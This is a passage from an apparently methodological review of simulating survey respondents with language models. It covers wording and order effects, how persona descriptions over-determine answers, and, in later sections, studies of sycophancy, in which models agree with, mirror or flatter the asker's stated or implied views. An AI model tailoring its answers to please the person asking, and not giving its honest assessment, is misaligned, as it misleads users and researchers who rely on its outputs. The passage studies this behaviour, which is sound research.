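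Typos are a better test, because people read past them. Even Llama 2 70B, the most humanlike of the models Tjuatja and colleagues tested, reacted significantly to scrambled spelling in three of the five groups of questions. Unlike people, the models were also unlikely to react to a change of wording when their original answers had been uncertain.

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) added the direct human comparison that the earlier study lacked. It gave the same altered instructions to five open models and to people. Both judged how offensive a text was or what emotion it expressed, which only partly resembles answering a survey. Ten people judged each text under each of ten versions of the instructions. Typos and a reversed order of labels changed people's judgments less than the models', while a different set of labels changed both. The older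 finding about typos still held in 2025 for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the study did not test the leading commercial models.

### Questions with a respectable answer

On sensitive subjects, both people and models tend to give answers that others would approve of, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) tested whether different wording would reduce this bias in models.

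One study built 5,441 simulated respondents from eight traits in the 2020 American National Election Studies and asked each one ten questions, using Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. With the original wording, GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same answer about racial diversity for every simulated person, although real opinion varied widely. The study drew each trait separately, so its sample would have contained more liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats than the real one, which may explain some of the mismatch.

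The four strategies were:

- **Neutral rewording.** The prompt dropped words such as "good" and "bad" and asked what "this respondent" would think.
- **Reverse-coding.** The prompt turned the question around, for example by asking about agreement that climate change is *unrelated* to severe weather.
- **A rational primer.** The prompt told the model that it valued logic and evidence.
- **A sincerity preamble.** The prompt promised that nobody would judge the answers, as surveys on sensitive subjects often do.

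Chapala and colleagues scored the results by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.103 with the original wording, 0.079 with neutral rewording, 0.143 with the primer and 0.148 with the preamble. Reverse-coding, which suited only six of the questions, scored 0.242, partly because reversing a question can change its subject. For example, the opposite of a man working while a woman keeps house became a couple sharing both jobs, which people may judge on different grounds.

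Neutral rewording improved the match on nine of the ten questions for the smaller Llama model, six for GPT-4.1-mini and only two for the larger Llama. It seems to work by making answers more varied, which helps when nearly every simulated person has given the respectable answer. But the larger Llama's answers were already polarized and became more so. For GPT-4.1-mini, the divergence fell from 0.254 to 0.186 on racial diversity but rose from 0.044 to 0.104 on income inequality. The pattern was similar when the answers were compared with the 2024 survey.

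The rewording changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the neutral vocabulary or the third person caused the effect. The real respondents also answered only the original questions. When a reworded prompt brings simulated answers closer to theirs, it offsets one error with a change whose effect on people nobody measured. Still, the simulations clearly overstated a human tendency on some questions, and the sincerity preamble increased the overstatement. Chapala and colleagues suspect that a promise not to judge suggests to the model that someone is evaluating it.

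### Question order

In a 1997 poll, Gallup asked half the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and then whether Al Gore was, and asked the other half in the opposite order. When Clinton came first, 50% called him honest, compared with 57% when he came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%.

Underneath such shifts there is a surprising regularity. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two questions, and let $P_{AB}$ be the share of people giving a pair of answers when $A$ comes first. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question" equality, is

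$$P_{AB}(\text{yes},\text{no}) + P_{AB}(\text{no},\text{yes}) = P_{BA}(\text{yes},\text{no}) + P_{BA}(\text{no},\text{yes}).$$

The share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other is the same whichever question comes first. In the Gallup poll, the shares were 22.1% and 22.5%. This equality held closely across 72 datasets, most of them national surveys. It comes from a theory of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which answering one question changes the state that produces the next answer.

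Repetition can produce the equality without anything quantum. If 40% of people repeated their first answer and the rest said what they would have said anyway, Clinton would move from 50% to about 57% and Gore from 68% to about 61%, close to the real figures. The share giving mixed answers would be 30% in both orders. That is too high for this poll, and Kang notes that the repetition explanation fails across the wider human data. But the example shows how answers can shift while the share of mixed answers stays fixed.

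Kang tested whether Qwen3-4B, a language model, satisfies the equality on 18 pairs of questions. After the model answered the first question, Kang inserted each possible answer into the conversation in turn and measured the model's reply to the second. The model's answers violated the equality on 13 pairs. Most of these violations are weak evidence of how the model handles question order, because its answers were nearly certain on 17 of the 18 pairs, with one option usually getting more than 99% of the probability.

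When the question order changes, a respondent this certain can only keep its answer or reverse it. One question pair satisfied the equality trivially, because the model always gave both questions the same answer. The equality held even though the model said yes to both 39% of the time in one order and never in the other.

Those figures also depended partly on which option was labeled A and which B. Kang asked each question with both labelings. For one question pair, the gap between the two sides of the equality was −0.56 with one labeling and +0.92 with the other. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll still left its answers nearly certain for seven of the eight pairs.

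This result comes from one small model, so it cannot show that simulations in general exaggerate question-order effects. It does change how to read the near-even split that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found after shuffling the options. That split made a model seem to represent best whichever group's real answers were also closest to even. Kang's instruction-tuned model has the opposite problem, since its answers hardly vary. A silicon sample could still reproduce a 7-point shift if about 7 in 100 of its simulated people reversed their answers, but the variety would have to come from the descriptions of those people.

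### Why partisan answers stayed similar

Aldahoul and colleagues got a more reassuring result with 92 policy questions from a large American election survey. Their standard prompt told the model to "pretend" to be a U.S. voter. In other versions, they changed the verb, dropped the role, or asked the model to answer "as an LLM". They also tested newer models than the other studies here, including GPT-5.4.

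To compare two sets of answers they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Across 33 models, the average kappa was about 0.7 both when the prompt used a different verb and when it left out the role, and above 0.6 when the models answered "as an LLM". The comparison excluded ten other models that took a side on fewer than half the questions in at least one version, and those may be the models most sensitive to framing.

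Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions "essentially invariant" to the verb, which somewhat overstates their stability. If a model supports half of the proposals in both versions, chance agreement is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.7 means that 85% of answers match, so about 14 of the 92 would differ. An average over many questions can still change little, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

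The experiment also varied less than the others did, because it changed the instruction around the question but not the question itself. Most questions offered two options, so option order could affect answers less than it could on a ten-point scale. In a separate check with shuffled options, answers were largely consistent except in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model.

The subject probably also helped keep the answers stable, because the questions concerned familiar partisan disputes, on which instruction-tuned models have firm leanings. Three base models were near the political center, apart from one result for Llama 3.1 70B, and their instruction-tuned versions all moved close to the average strong Democrat. Models have no such leaning to keep their answers stable on a question about a local street closure.

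Finally, the prompts ran at a temperature of zero, where the model gives its most probable answer nearly every time. If a change of wording cut the probability of "support" from 0.95 to 0.55, the recorded answer would still be "support", while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 would reverse it. Rupprecht and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each version, so they could detect shifts like the drop from 0.95 to 0.55.

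## How much does the answer depend on how the person is described?

An asker who writes a persona prompt chooses which facts about the person to include, how to express them, and where in the prompt to put them. Expression and position usually change survey answers slightly, though they can greatly change what a simulated person writes in free text. The choice of facts matters more, especially when one of them resembles the question.

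Any shift that comes from wording or position alone is leakage, because real people never see the description. Shifts that come from added facts are harder to judge. If the asker adds that a woman has no car, the prediction of her view on a street closure should change, but it is hard to know by how much.

### How to express the facts, and where to put them

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected persona prompts from 47 papers. Some told the model to be the person ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some asked it to think of such a person, and some opened with a short interview in which the person states her race and gender and the model continues answering as her. The prompts conveyed race and gender in ordinary words, as labeled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". Combining these options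 gives nine types of prompt, which the researchers tested on five open models for 15 combinations of race and gender.

The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, and the researchers counted "marked" words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group of white people or men. Examples were "heritage" for Asian women and "resilience" for Black men. The interview format and the surnames produced the fewest marked words in all five models. Although every prompt was in English, one model wrote 99% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic people in another language when the prompt asked it to think of "a Hispanic woman" or similar. It never did so when the prompt used the interview format or a surname. Writers probably seldom call someone "a Hispanic woman" unless her ethnicity is the subject, so the phrase may lead a model to make ethnicity the subject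 too.

On survey questions, the effect was much smaller. Lutz and colleagues put 100 Pew questions to eight of the simulated groups and compared the answers with those of real Americans. They measured how far along the scale the simulated answers would have to move to match the real ones. For the best model, the average distance was 0.14 when the prompt said "You are" and 0.12 in the interview format, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Every type of prompt with a surname scored 0.14, so surnames did not help here. Two of the five models did worse than random. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, gave a single option more than 99.9% of the probability in 88% of cases.

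A surname can also add details the asker didn't intend. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe people living in France, including a 35-year-old "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared the clues a chatbot might use to infer who its user is. The models advised the user rather than playing them, so the results apply only loosely to simulated people. The clue was a name, an explicit statement such as the user's age, or an earlier conversation, which reveals something through its subject and writing style. Names and statements appeared either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) or in the user's message. People wrote some of the earlier conversations, and language models wrote others. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 gave 10.5 million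 responses on topics such as medical advice, salaries and political issues.

The researchers then checked whether answers differed significantly by age, gender or race in each of eight tasks, for 24 comparisons in total. Answers differed in one comparison when the clue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was real people's past conversations, and in 20 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message. Only two of the nine differences found with past conversations also appeared with any other clue. When the prompt stated an older age, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher and told users to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often. On two tasks, the gap between Black and white users had opposite directions with past conversations and with explicit statements. Weeber and colleagues also cite a similar study by Tonneau and colleagues, in which dialect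 and explicit statements had the strongest effects.

Even so, the results for different clues correlated at between 0.91 and 0.96. Such figures can be reassuring when they should not be, because most of the variation lies between questions. Suppose the share of "yes" answers varies across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and each clue adds its own unrelated shifts with a standard deviation of 7 points. The correlation between two clues is then

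$$\frac{30^2}{30^2+7^2} \approx 0.95,$$

although shifts of 7 points could easily create or reverse a difference between groups.

The evidence on where to put the description is thin. Weeber and colleagues found that descriptions had stronger effects in the user's message than in the system prompt, which they attribute to the message being closer to the question. They note that Neumann and colleagues had found the opposite in a study of bias. For now, an asker has little basis for preferring either position and good reason to try both.

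### Which facts to include

Adding basic demographic facts may barely improve the answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on more than 70,000 pairs, each combining an American participant in the World Values Survey with one of 31 survey questions. The models answered each question once with no description and once as the participant, described by eight facts: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Llama-2-13B matched the participant's real answer 37.0% of the time without the description and 36.6% with it. Qwen3-4B matched it 39.1% of the time without the description and 39.8% with it. Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of the time.

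The paper's abstract overstates its results when it says that descriptions significantly worsened performance in many cases. Neither model's performance changed significantly overall. It dropped clearly only for a few small groups, such as people who had never had a job, where the Llama model's matches fell from 39% to 31%. Both models are small, and stronger ones might use the same facts better.

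Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, chose the facts describing each person to suit the question being predicted. They used two American and two German surveys, each with roughly 200 to 600 questions, and picked 20 questions per survey to predict. They described each person by that person's answers to five other questions. Picking the five whose answers correlated most strongly with the target answer among real respondents worked best. Asking the language model which facts would be most useful worked less well, and its choices were unstable, with the largest Llama model making the same top choice in only 58% of repeated runs.

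Every selection method beat using no description. This seems to conflict with Taday Morocho and colleagues, but they scored something different from Fröhling and colleagues, who compared whole distributions of answers. A model with no description tends to repeat one answer, so almost any relevant description improves the distribution by spreading the answers out, even if it assigns them to the wrong people. The descriptions worked best on questions that divide people, while models without them did better on questions where most people agree.

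Adding facts about the person can make the answers worse. Fröhling and colleagues cite a test on tasks with correct answers in which irrelevant details, such as a favorite color, reduced accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

A researcher can test whether a model gives a fact the right weight by changing that fact and keeping the rest of the description the same. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) did this with 37 models, using descriptions from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about work and organizational change. Changing whether the person was a manager moved simulated answers by 0.49 standard deviations, and real managers differed from other employees by 0.46. Changing education moved simulated answers by 0.33, compared with a difference of 0.44 among real employees. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06. The human data supported an effect of role but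 not of gender, so the models had not invented a gender gap.

The close match for role is weaker evidence than it looks. Real managers may also be older or better educated than their staff, and those differences would contribute to the real gap of 0.46. The swap changed only the role, so if part of the real gap has other causes, a shift of 0.49 is too large. The survey was also too small for most of its group comparisons to detect a small difference, so it might have missed a modest real gender gap.

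### When the description decides too much

People who share many characteristics still disagree, and *Answering the persona, not the person* measures how much simulated people with the same characteristics do. The study used 14,000 simulated respondents across 28 countries, each based on one real participant in the European Social Survey. Each description listed 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their life, and their own ratings of 21 personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions that the real participants had also answered.

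The researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers the 31 attributes could predict. To put people and models on the same scale, they used

$$\text{explained variation} = R^2 \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{simulated answers})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{human answers})},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the simulated variation that the description predicts. A value of 1 equals all the variation in real people's answers to that question. The average was 0.19 for the real people, 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Gemini. The paper calls this over-determination: the description fixes the simulated answer much more firmly than it fixes the answer of the person it describes.

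Sampling the same simulated person repeatedly does not solve the problem. For GPT-5-mini, the variation between repeated answers was only 12% of the variation among real people that the description left unexplained. Noise in the human answers is also unlikely to explain the gap with GPT-5-mini, since random error would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

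In one case, the description had too little effect on the answer. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" to a question about politics for 89% of its simulated people, while only 33% of the real participants chose it. A longer description is unlikely to help much if the model gives almost everyone the same answer.

### When the description contains the answer

Both models relied most heavily on attributes that resembled the question. One question asked whether the government should reduce differences in income, and the description included how much the person valued equal treatment and equal opportunities. Among real participants, that rating accounted for about 1% of the variation in answers, less than their country did. For GPT-5-mini it accounted for 23%, on the same human scale. People who value equal treatment disagree widely about redistribution, but the model mostly answered as if valuing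 equal treatment implied supporting redistribution.

A description is circular when it includes an attitude so close to the question that the answer mainly repeats it. One of the 31 attributes was how much the person valued "doing what is told and following rules", and one of the questions was whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. For both models, the description produced about 1.2 times as much variation in these answers as there was in total among real people. A finding that simulated rule-followers want obedient children would mostly reflect what the prompt said about them.

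When a model just repeats the description it was given, this is easier to notice in conversation than in a survey. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Simulacrum of Stories*, interviewed 19 qualitative researchers who had tried questioning a language model instead of people, and some noticed the model repeating the persona back to them. In a survey, the simulated person only picks an option and the reader sees only a percentage, so the reader can't tell that the answer was already in the description.

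Fröhling and colleagues removed duplicates of the question they were predicting from the facts used to describe each person, which avoids the most obvious circularity. Other questions on the same subject could still get through, and a method that selects facts by highest correlation will tend to pick them. The researchers did not examine which facts it chose. Near-duplicates are not a problem for forecasting, where they may be the best predictors available, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a group thinks about an issue, or why, because the description then already contains part of the answer.

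### Evidence about the person, or the asker's theory?

A description can legitimately include an attitude closely related to the question being asked. In the Main Street example, the nurse's worry about traffic injuries came from the designer's theory of what nurses are like. If she had instead mentioned the worry to an interviewer, it would be evidence about her, and a good simulation should use it.

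True facts can also add up to a theory, depending on which ones the asker leaves out. The nurse may worry about traffic injuries *and* drive almost everywhere. A description that mentions only the worry contains nothing false, but it still favors the closure. (A designer who keeps adjusting the facts until the result looks right has gone a step further.)

When a language model writes the description, it is harder to tell whether a result comes from the person's data or from the model's rewriting. *Answering the persona, not the person* avoided this by using participants' recorded answers with the survey's own labels, so none of the coherence it measured could come from a model's rewriting. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite research in which simulated populations drifted away from real outcomes as a language model generated more of their attributes.

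An asker can check a description in three steps:

1. Trace every line to something the person said or did before anyone chose the question. A line with no such source is the asker's theory, however plausible it is.
2. Remove the lines closest in meaning to the question and run the simulation again. Also repeat the original prompt unchanged, to see how much the answers vary by chance.
3. Find out what the removed lines are worth among real people, by comparing those who have the attitude with everyone who fits the rest of the description.

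Suppose simulated support for closing Main Street is 77% when the nurse's description includes the line about traffic injuries and 50% when it doesn't. Suppose also that in a real survey, 52% of women who fit the rest of the description support the closure, as do 58% of those who also worry about traffic injuries. The difference is 6 points among real people and 27 in the simulation, so the model has added 21 points that the worry does not justify. If the designer made up the worry, the other 6 points have no basis either.

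Removing several related lines at once works better than removing one, because models rely on other lines when one is removed. In an early version of the European experiment, removing the most influential attribute made the next one dominant on 13 of the 15 questions. When the researchers then removed the top three together, GPT-5-mini's answers changed 53% of the time, compared with 30% when they repeated the same prompt. The description also explained about half as much variation as before.

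Shortening the descriptions made the model's answers more uniform, with the most common option rising from 45% to 55% of answers. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, removing the top three attributes increased the description's influence, because the model relied instead on how much the person liked trying new things. An asker who deletes a suspect line from the description may therefore get an equally firm answer based on a worse clue.

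The third step needs a survey that asked about both the attitude and the issue, and an asker who has one may not need the simulation. For a new question, the closest substitute is an older question on the same subject. Where no human data exist, tracing the sources can still reveal invented details, but it can't show whether the model gives too much weight to a true one. To check for one-sided selection, the asker can draw several other sets of facts at random from the same person's record. If the nurse supports the closure under the designer's set but opposes it under most of the others, her support depends on which facts the designer chose.

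## Do simulated people agree with the view the asker signals?

An asker can leave the description of a person alone and still influence her answer by revealing an opinion. Suppose three askers put the same question to the retired nurse from Ohio: should the law let doctors help terminally ill patients end their lives? The three prompts describe her in identical words. One asker is neutral, one mentions being in favor of assisted dying, and one mentions being opposed. This is an asker-swap test, which changes only what the prompt reveals about the asker. Its main result is a gap,

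$$G = S(\text{asker in favor}) - S(\text{asker opposed}),$$

where $S$ is the share of simulated answers that support assisted dying. If support is 65% with the favorable asker and 35% with the opposed one, $G$ is 30 points.

A gap like this can have two causes that look the same in the results. The model's usual assistant persona may be agreeing with the user, as it would if the prompt hadn't mentioned a nurse. Or the model may be playing a courteous woman who avoids contradicting strangers. Real people do that too, so a faithful simulation should include agreement that comes from her character, but no more than the real nurse would show.

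Making the nurse blunt could help tell them apart. If a nurse who enjoys an argument gives way to the asker as much as a courteous one does, her character is probably not the cause.

### Agreement, mirroring and praise

Researchers use the word sycophancy for several behaviors, including agreement, mirroring and praise. In agreement, a simulated nurse supports assisted dying because the asker does. In mirroring, the asker never mentions assisted dying but seems, for example, devoutly religious, and the nurse's answer takes on that outlook. In praise, the nurse tells the asker that the question is thoughtful, which may affect the tone of an interview transcript but doesn't directly change the percentage of simulated people who hold a view.

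Praise, agreement with a user who is right, and agreement with a user who is wrong are partly separate inside a model. For each one, Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity over replies that showed the behavior and subtracted the average over replies that did not. This gave a "direction" for each behavior. In the early layers, the two directions for agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to 0.07.

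So a model can agree with a user in two internally different ways, even when the words are the same. The main experiments used only arithmetic and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew. A simulated nurse's opinion on assisted dying has no correct answer to compare it with, and the nearest equivalent is what she would have said to a neutral asker. It is still an open question whether models have separate directions for a character who agrees and a character who gives in.

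Jain, Park and colleagues found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) that agreement and mirroring also respond to different things. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models each student's history before asking for new replies. To test agreement, they used stories adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model failed to suggest that the person had done anything wrong. A short memory profile of the student raised that rate by 45 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 points in Claude Sonnet 4, but had no significant effect in GPT 5.1. In Llama 4 Scout, even a long conversation that had nothing to do with the student raised it by 15 points.

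Mirroring needed more specific information. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely the models' explanations of political issues reflected their own views. Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately than when it could not infer them at all.

This suggests that the asker's view could affect the simulated nurse through messages sent before the question. A researcher who runs the simulation at the end of a long working conversation, or in an account that remembers earlier ones, may have already told the model a lot about their politics. The nurse should mirror that outlook only if the earlier messages revealed it, though general agreeableness could rise either way.

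### Does playing a character help?

An ordinary chatbot often agrees with its user, partly because of how developers train it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no special instructions agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-option questions about philosophy, language research and politics. An assistant that ignored the user's view would have agreed about 50% of the time. If users held each view equally often, the measured rates correspond to a $G$ of 43 to 60 points.

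Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested whether models still agree with users when they play a character. They wrote 275 personas, from an investor who strips the assets of failing factories to a monk who prays for the suffering, and had 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters play each one. Every persona answered 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement, usually with a phrase like "Don't you agree?". The prompts covered 33 subjects, including death and end-of-life choices. Agreement scored 1, partial agreement or partial disagreement 0.5, and disagreement 0. The models also answered a 40-item personality questionnaire as each persona, which measured how trusting, altruistic, cooperative and sympathetic the character was.

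In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. The differences were small in absolute terms. In Llama 3.1 8B, which had the strongest correlation, the more agreeable half of the personas averaged 0.09 and the less agreeable half 0.01. No model among the nine showed a larger difference than about 0.08. The paper calls some of these effects large because it divides them by the spread among a model's personas, which was also small. (Its abstract gives a maximum standardized effect of 2.33, but the largest in its tables is 1.28.)

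Whether a model played a character made more difference than the character's temperament. All nine models agreed with the asker less as personas than as a plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 as an assistant and averaged 0.05 as a persona. The line Shah and colleagues fitted to its scores reaches only 0.24 for the most agreeable persona possible.

On these figures, a warm nurse would agree with an asker a few points more often than a hard-nosed one, and both would agree less often than the assistant. But the figures don't show whether the asker's opinion changed anyone's answer. One prompt suggests that people who talk about their mental health at work are looking for attention, which a trauma therapist persona would presumably reject no matter who asked. To find $G$, the same persona would also have to be given the opposite opinion, and Shah and colleagues report no such comparison.

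Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how far a user's opinion and political profile shifted the slant of models' comments. They wrote 450 political dilemmas and gave each a short invented news item with evidence for both sides. Models commented on the item under four conditions: with nothing before it, after a paragraph in which the user argued for the left or the right, after a profile of the user's political type, or after both. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 being tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). For five models, they repeated the experiment with the model playing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character.

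The character affected the model's starting position. In three of the five models, it explained 21% to 25% of the variance in scores, more than the user's profile or opinion did. But whether the model was playing a character explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user shifted its position.

The two results are compatible, because Shah and colleagues measured how often a model agrees with the asker, and Fu and colleagues measured how much the asker shifts its answers. Suppose that with a neutral asker, an assistant supports assisted dying 50% of the time and a persona supports it 20% of the time, and that an asker who favors it adds 15 points to each. The assistant then agrees with that asker 65% of the time and the persona 35%, so the persona looks much less sycophantic even though the asker moved both by the same amount.

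The results of Fu and colleagues are more relevant here because leakage depends on the shift. A persona prompt gives the nurse her own starting point but probably doesn't protect it from the asker. The shift was about as large with a character as without one, so most of it more likely comes from the assistant than from the character. However, the three characters differed in politics and not in temperament, so nobody has yet compared a blunt nurse with a courteous one. Models also scored the responses, and in a check on 100 of them, their scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.63.

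### Signaling a view without stating it

The size and direction of the shift depended heavily on the model. Without a role, Llama 3.3 70B's answers were 10.3 points further right, on a scale 20 points wide, when the user argued for the right than when the user argued for the left. The difference was only 1.1 points for Qwen3-32B, and Kimi K2.5 moved 5.2 points in the opposite direction. Depending on the model, the nurse might therefore move toward the asker's view, move away from it or barely change.

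Even when the user expressed no opinion, all 13 models shifted their answers toward the politics they associated with people who had the user's profile. Models that reacted more to a profile tended to react less to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5's answers shifted by up to 9 points with the profile alone, but a test that only states opinions would show little shift.

An asker who believes the prompt is neutral may still signal a view. Real surveys usually name their sponsor, and a prompt may do the same. If the prompt mentions that the study is for a Catholic hospital network or a right-to-die charity, the asker has signaled a view on assisted dying without stating one. The comments in the experiment also looked more balanced when only the profile had moved them than when an opinion had. The judges flagged 18% of comments as ignoring trade-offs when the model knew nothing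 about the user, 30% when it had a profile and 38% when it had read an opinion.

The comparison is imperfect because the prompt with the profile told the model that it was providing an analysis for a user with this background, which might reasonably sound like a request to tailor the answer. A sponsor's name in a survey prompt is a weaker cue.

### A hint compared with an instruction

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of stating an opinion and of also asking for support for it, in six models given no personas. In each prompt, a user stated a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, and asked a yes-or-no question about it. Half of the prompts added a line telling the model to focus on reasons and evidence that supported the user's view, or on those that challenged it. Each model answered 160 prompts ten times each, on ten subjects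 ranging from abortion to the angles of a triangle. The researchers included reversed versions of both the beliefs and the questions, so a model that ignored the user would agree with the user about half the time.

When given an instruction, the models followed it in 63% to 84% of answers, depending on the subject. When the user only stated a belief, the models agreed with it in 43% to 57% of answers. On abortion, the subject closest to assisted dying, the figures were 78.5% with an instruction and 50.8% with a stated belief.

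The 50.8% looks like no effect at all, and the researchers' test treats it that way, but it understates the influence of the user. In 9.6% of the answers about abortion the model took no side, and only 39.6% went against the user. If $A$ is the share of answers that side with the asker and $D$ the share that oppose the asker, averaged over askers of both views, then

$$G = A - D.$$

When the user stated only a belief, 50.8% of the answers agreed with it and 39.6% went the other way, a gap of about 11 points. With the instruction, 78.5% complied and 18.8% went the other way, a gap of about 60 points. The questions' extreme wording may also have hidden some of the belief's influence. A model that rates abortion as neither "totally justified" nor "totally unjustified" can answer no to both questions every time, and its score would be the same as if the user's belief had no effect.

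For the nurse, this predicts about 11 points more support when the asker mentions being in favor than when the asker mentions being opposed. If the asker also tells the model to concentrate on the reasons for that view, an overwhelming majority would agree with it. The second result is hardly sycophancy, since the model is following an instruction. But a simulation's prompt can contain milder versions of that instruction, such as "show how she comes to appreciate the benefits", and someone who sees only the final percentage won't know they were there.

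The researchers could adjust how much three of the six models reasoned before answering. Medium and high settings gave nearly identical results, so more reasoning is unlikely to remove the effect.

Llama 3.3 70B's tendency to agree with the asker differed between two studies, probably because the prompts differed. In the study by Adas and colleagues, it sided with users slightly less often than it opposed them, across all subjects. In the study by Fu and colleagues, a stated opinion influenced it more than any other model. One set of prompts contained a single sentence beginning "I personally believe" and required a yes or no. The other contained an emotional first-person paragraph that argued from the facts in the news item, and the model replied with up to 200 words of commentary.

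A paragraph like that gives the model arguments as well as showing which answer the asker wants. If an asker describes watching his father die in pain, the nurse's support for assisted dying could rise because the model defers to him or because he has made a good case, which could persuade a real nurse too. To measure deference, a study has to keep the arguments the same and change only which side the asker is on. The single-sentence prompts came closer to doing this.

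*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* uses a different kind of question set, which typically introduces the user with a short biography. The findings on profiles suggest that these biographies could explain part of the much larger gap.

### Adaptation or flattery?

Some researchers doubt that these tests measure sycophancy. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) had six models respond to 418 statements from a German voting-advice tool, which compares a user's answers with the parties' official positions. They then told the models who was speaking ("I am Friedrich Merz", with his party, age and profession) or whom to play ("You are Friedrich Merz"). They expected the models to keep more of their own leanings under "I am", but the two prompts shifted the answers in much the same way. With "I am", answers moved 8.7 points closer to the positions of Merz's party. The researchers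 concluded that personalization described the shift better than sycophancy did.

In a later review, Batzner and colleagues raised the same doubt about the field's tests in general. They advised researchers who have not asked people how the answers come across to write "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" instead of "sycophancy". Others have since started to ask people this. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had about 290 people in each of three studies rate replies from AI chatbots, and used the ratings to develop a questionnaire that measures sycophancy as people perceive it.

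The criticism is fair for a chatbot that gives advice. Someone who mentions being a Christian Democrat and asks about tax policy may well want to know how the options look from that perspective, and an answer that takes this into account is not necessarily flattery. But a simulated respondent such as the nurse isn't advising the asker, so the asker's politics give her no reason to change what she says about her own opinion.

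The German result may be more worrying for simulations than the researchers thought. If models treat "I am" and "You are" almost alike, they may not distinguish the user from the character, and prompts for simulated interviews often describe both. The 2024 experiment never put both in the same prompt, and its models are now old. Fu and colleagues combined them, using newer models, and found that the effects of the character and the user mostly added together, so the nurse's answers would partly reflect her own description and partly the asker's.

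The size of the error depends little on whether we call this flattery. Observers could rate the simulated nurse's reply as perfectly sincere even if it were 20 points away from what a real nurse would have told the same asker.

### How far would a real nurse defer?

Real respondents also adjust to the person asking, so survey organizations train interviewers to keep their opinions to themselves. Orne's volunteers did hours of pointless arithmetic for an experimenter. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people in conversation mirror each other's speech, values and fears.

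The best-known figure comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after several others, all working for Asch, had given the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that participants went along with the group in about 32% of these trials. This figure can't stand in for the nurse's, because Asch's participants faced a group rather than a single interviewer with an opinion, and they were judging line lengths rather than a matter of conscience.

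Language models reproduce classic psychological findings unevenly. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and that one never appeared. One sentence describing the persona could remove, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the effect, so a single line of description could change how deferential a simulated nurse is.

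*InterviewPlayground* (2026) offers the closest thing to a direct comparison, since the same AI interviewers questioned real and simulated participants. Both groups became frustrated when an interviewer repeated itself. When a question made them uncomfortable, though, simulated participants tended to refuse openly, with remarks such as "I don't really want to get into it", while real ones were less direct. The AI interviewers then moved on instead of probing further, so the refusals also changed what the rest of the interview covered. The simulated participants were less accommodating than the real ones in this experiment, but the interviewers weren't pushing a view, so it doesn't show how simulated people's opinions respond to the asker's.

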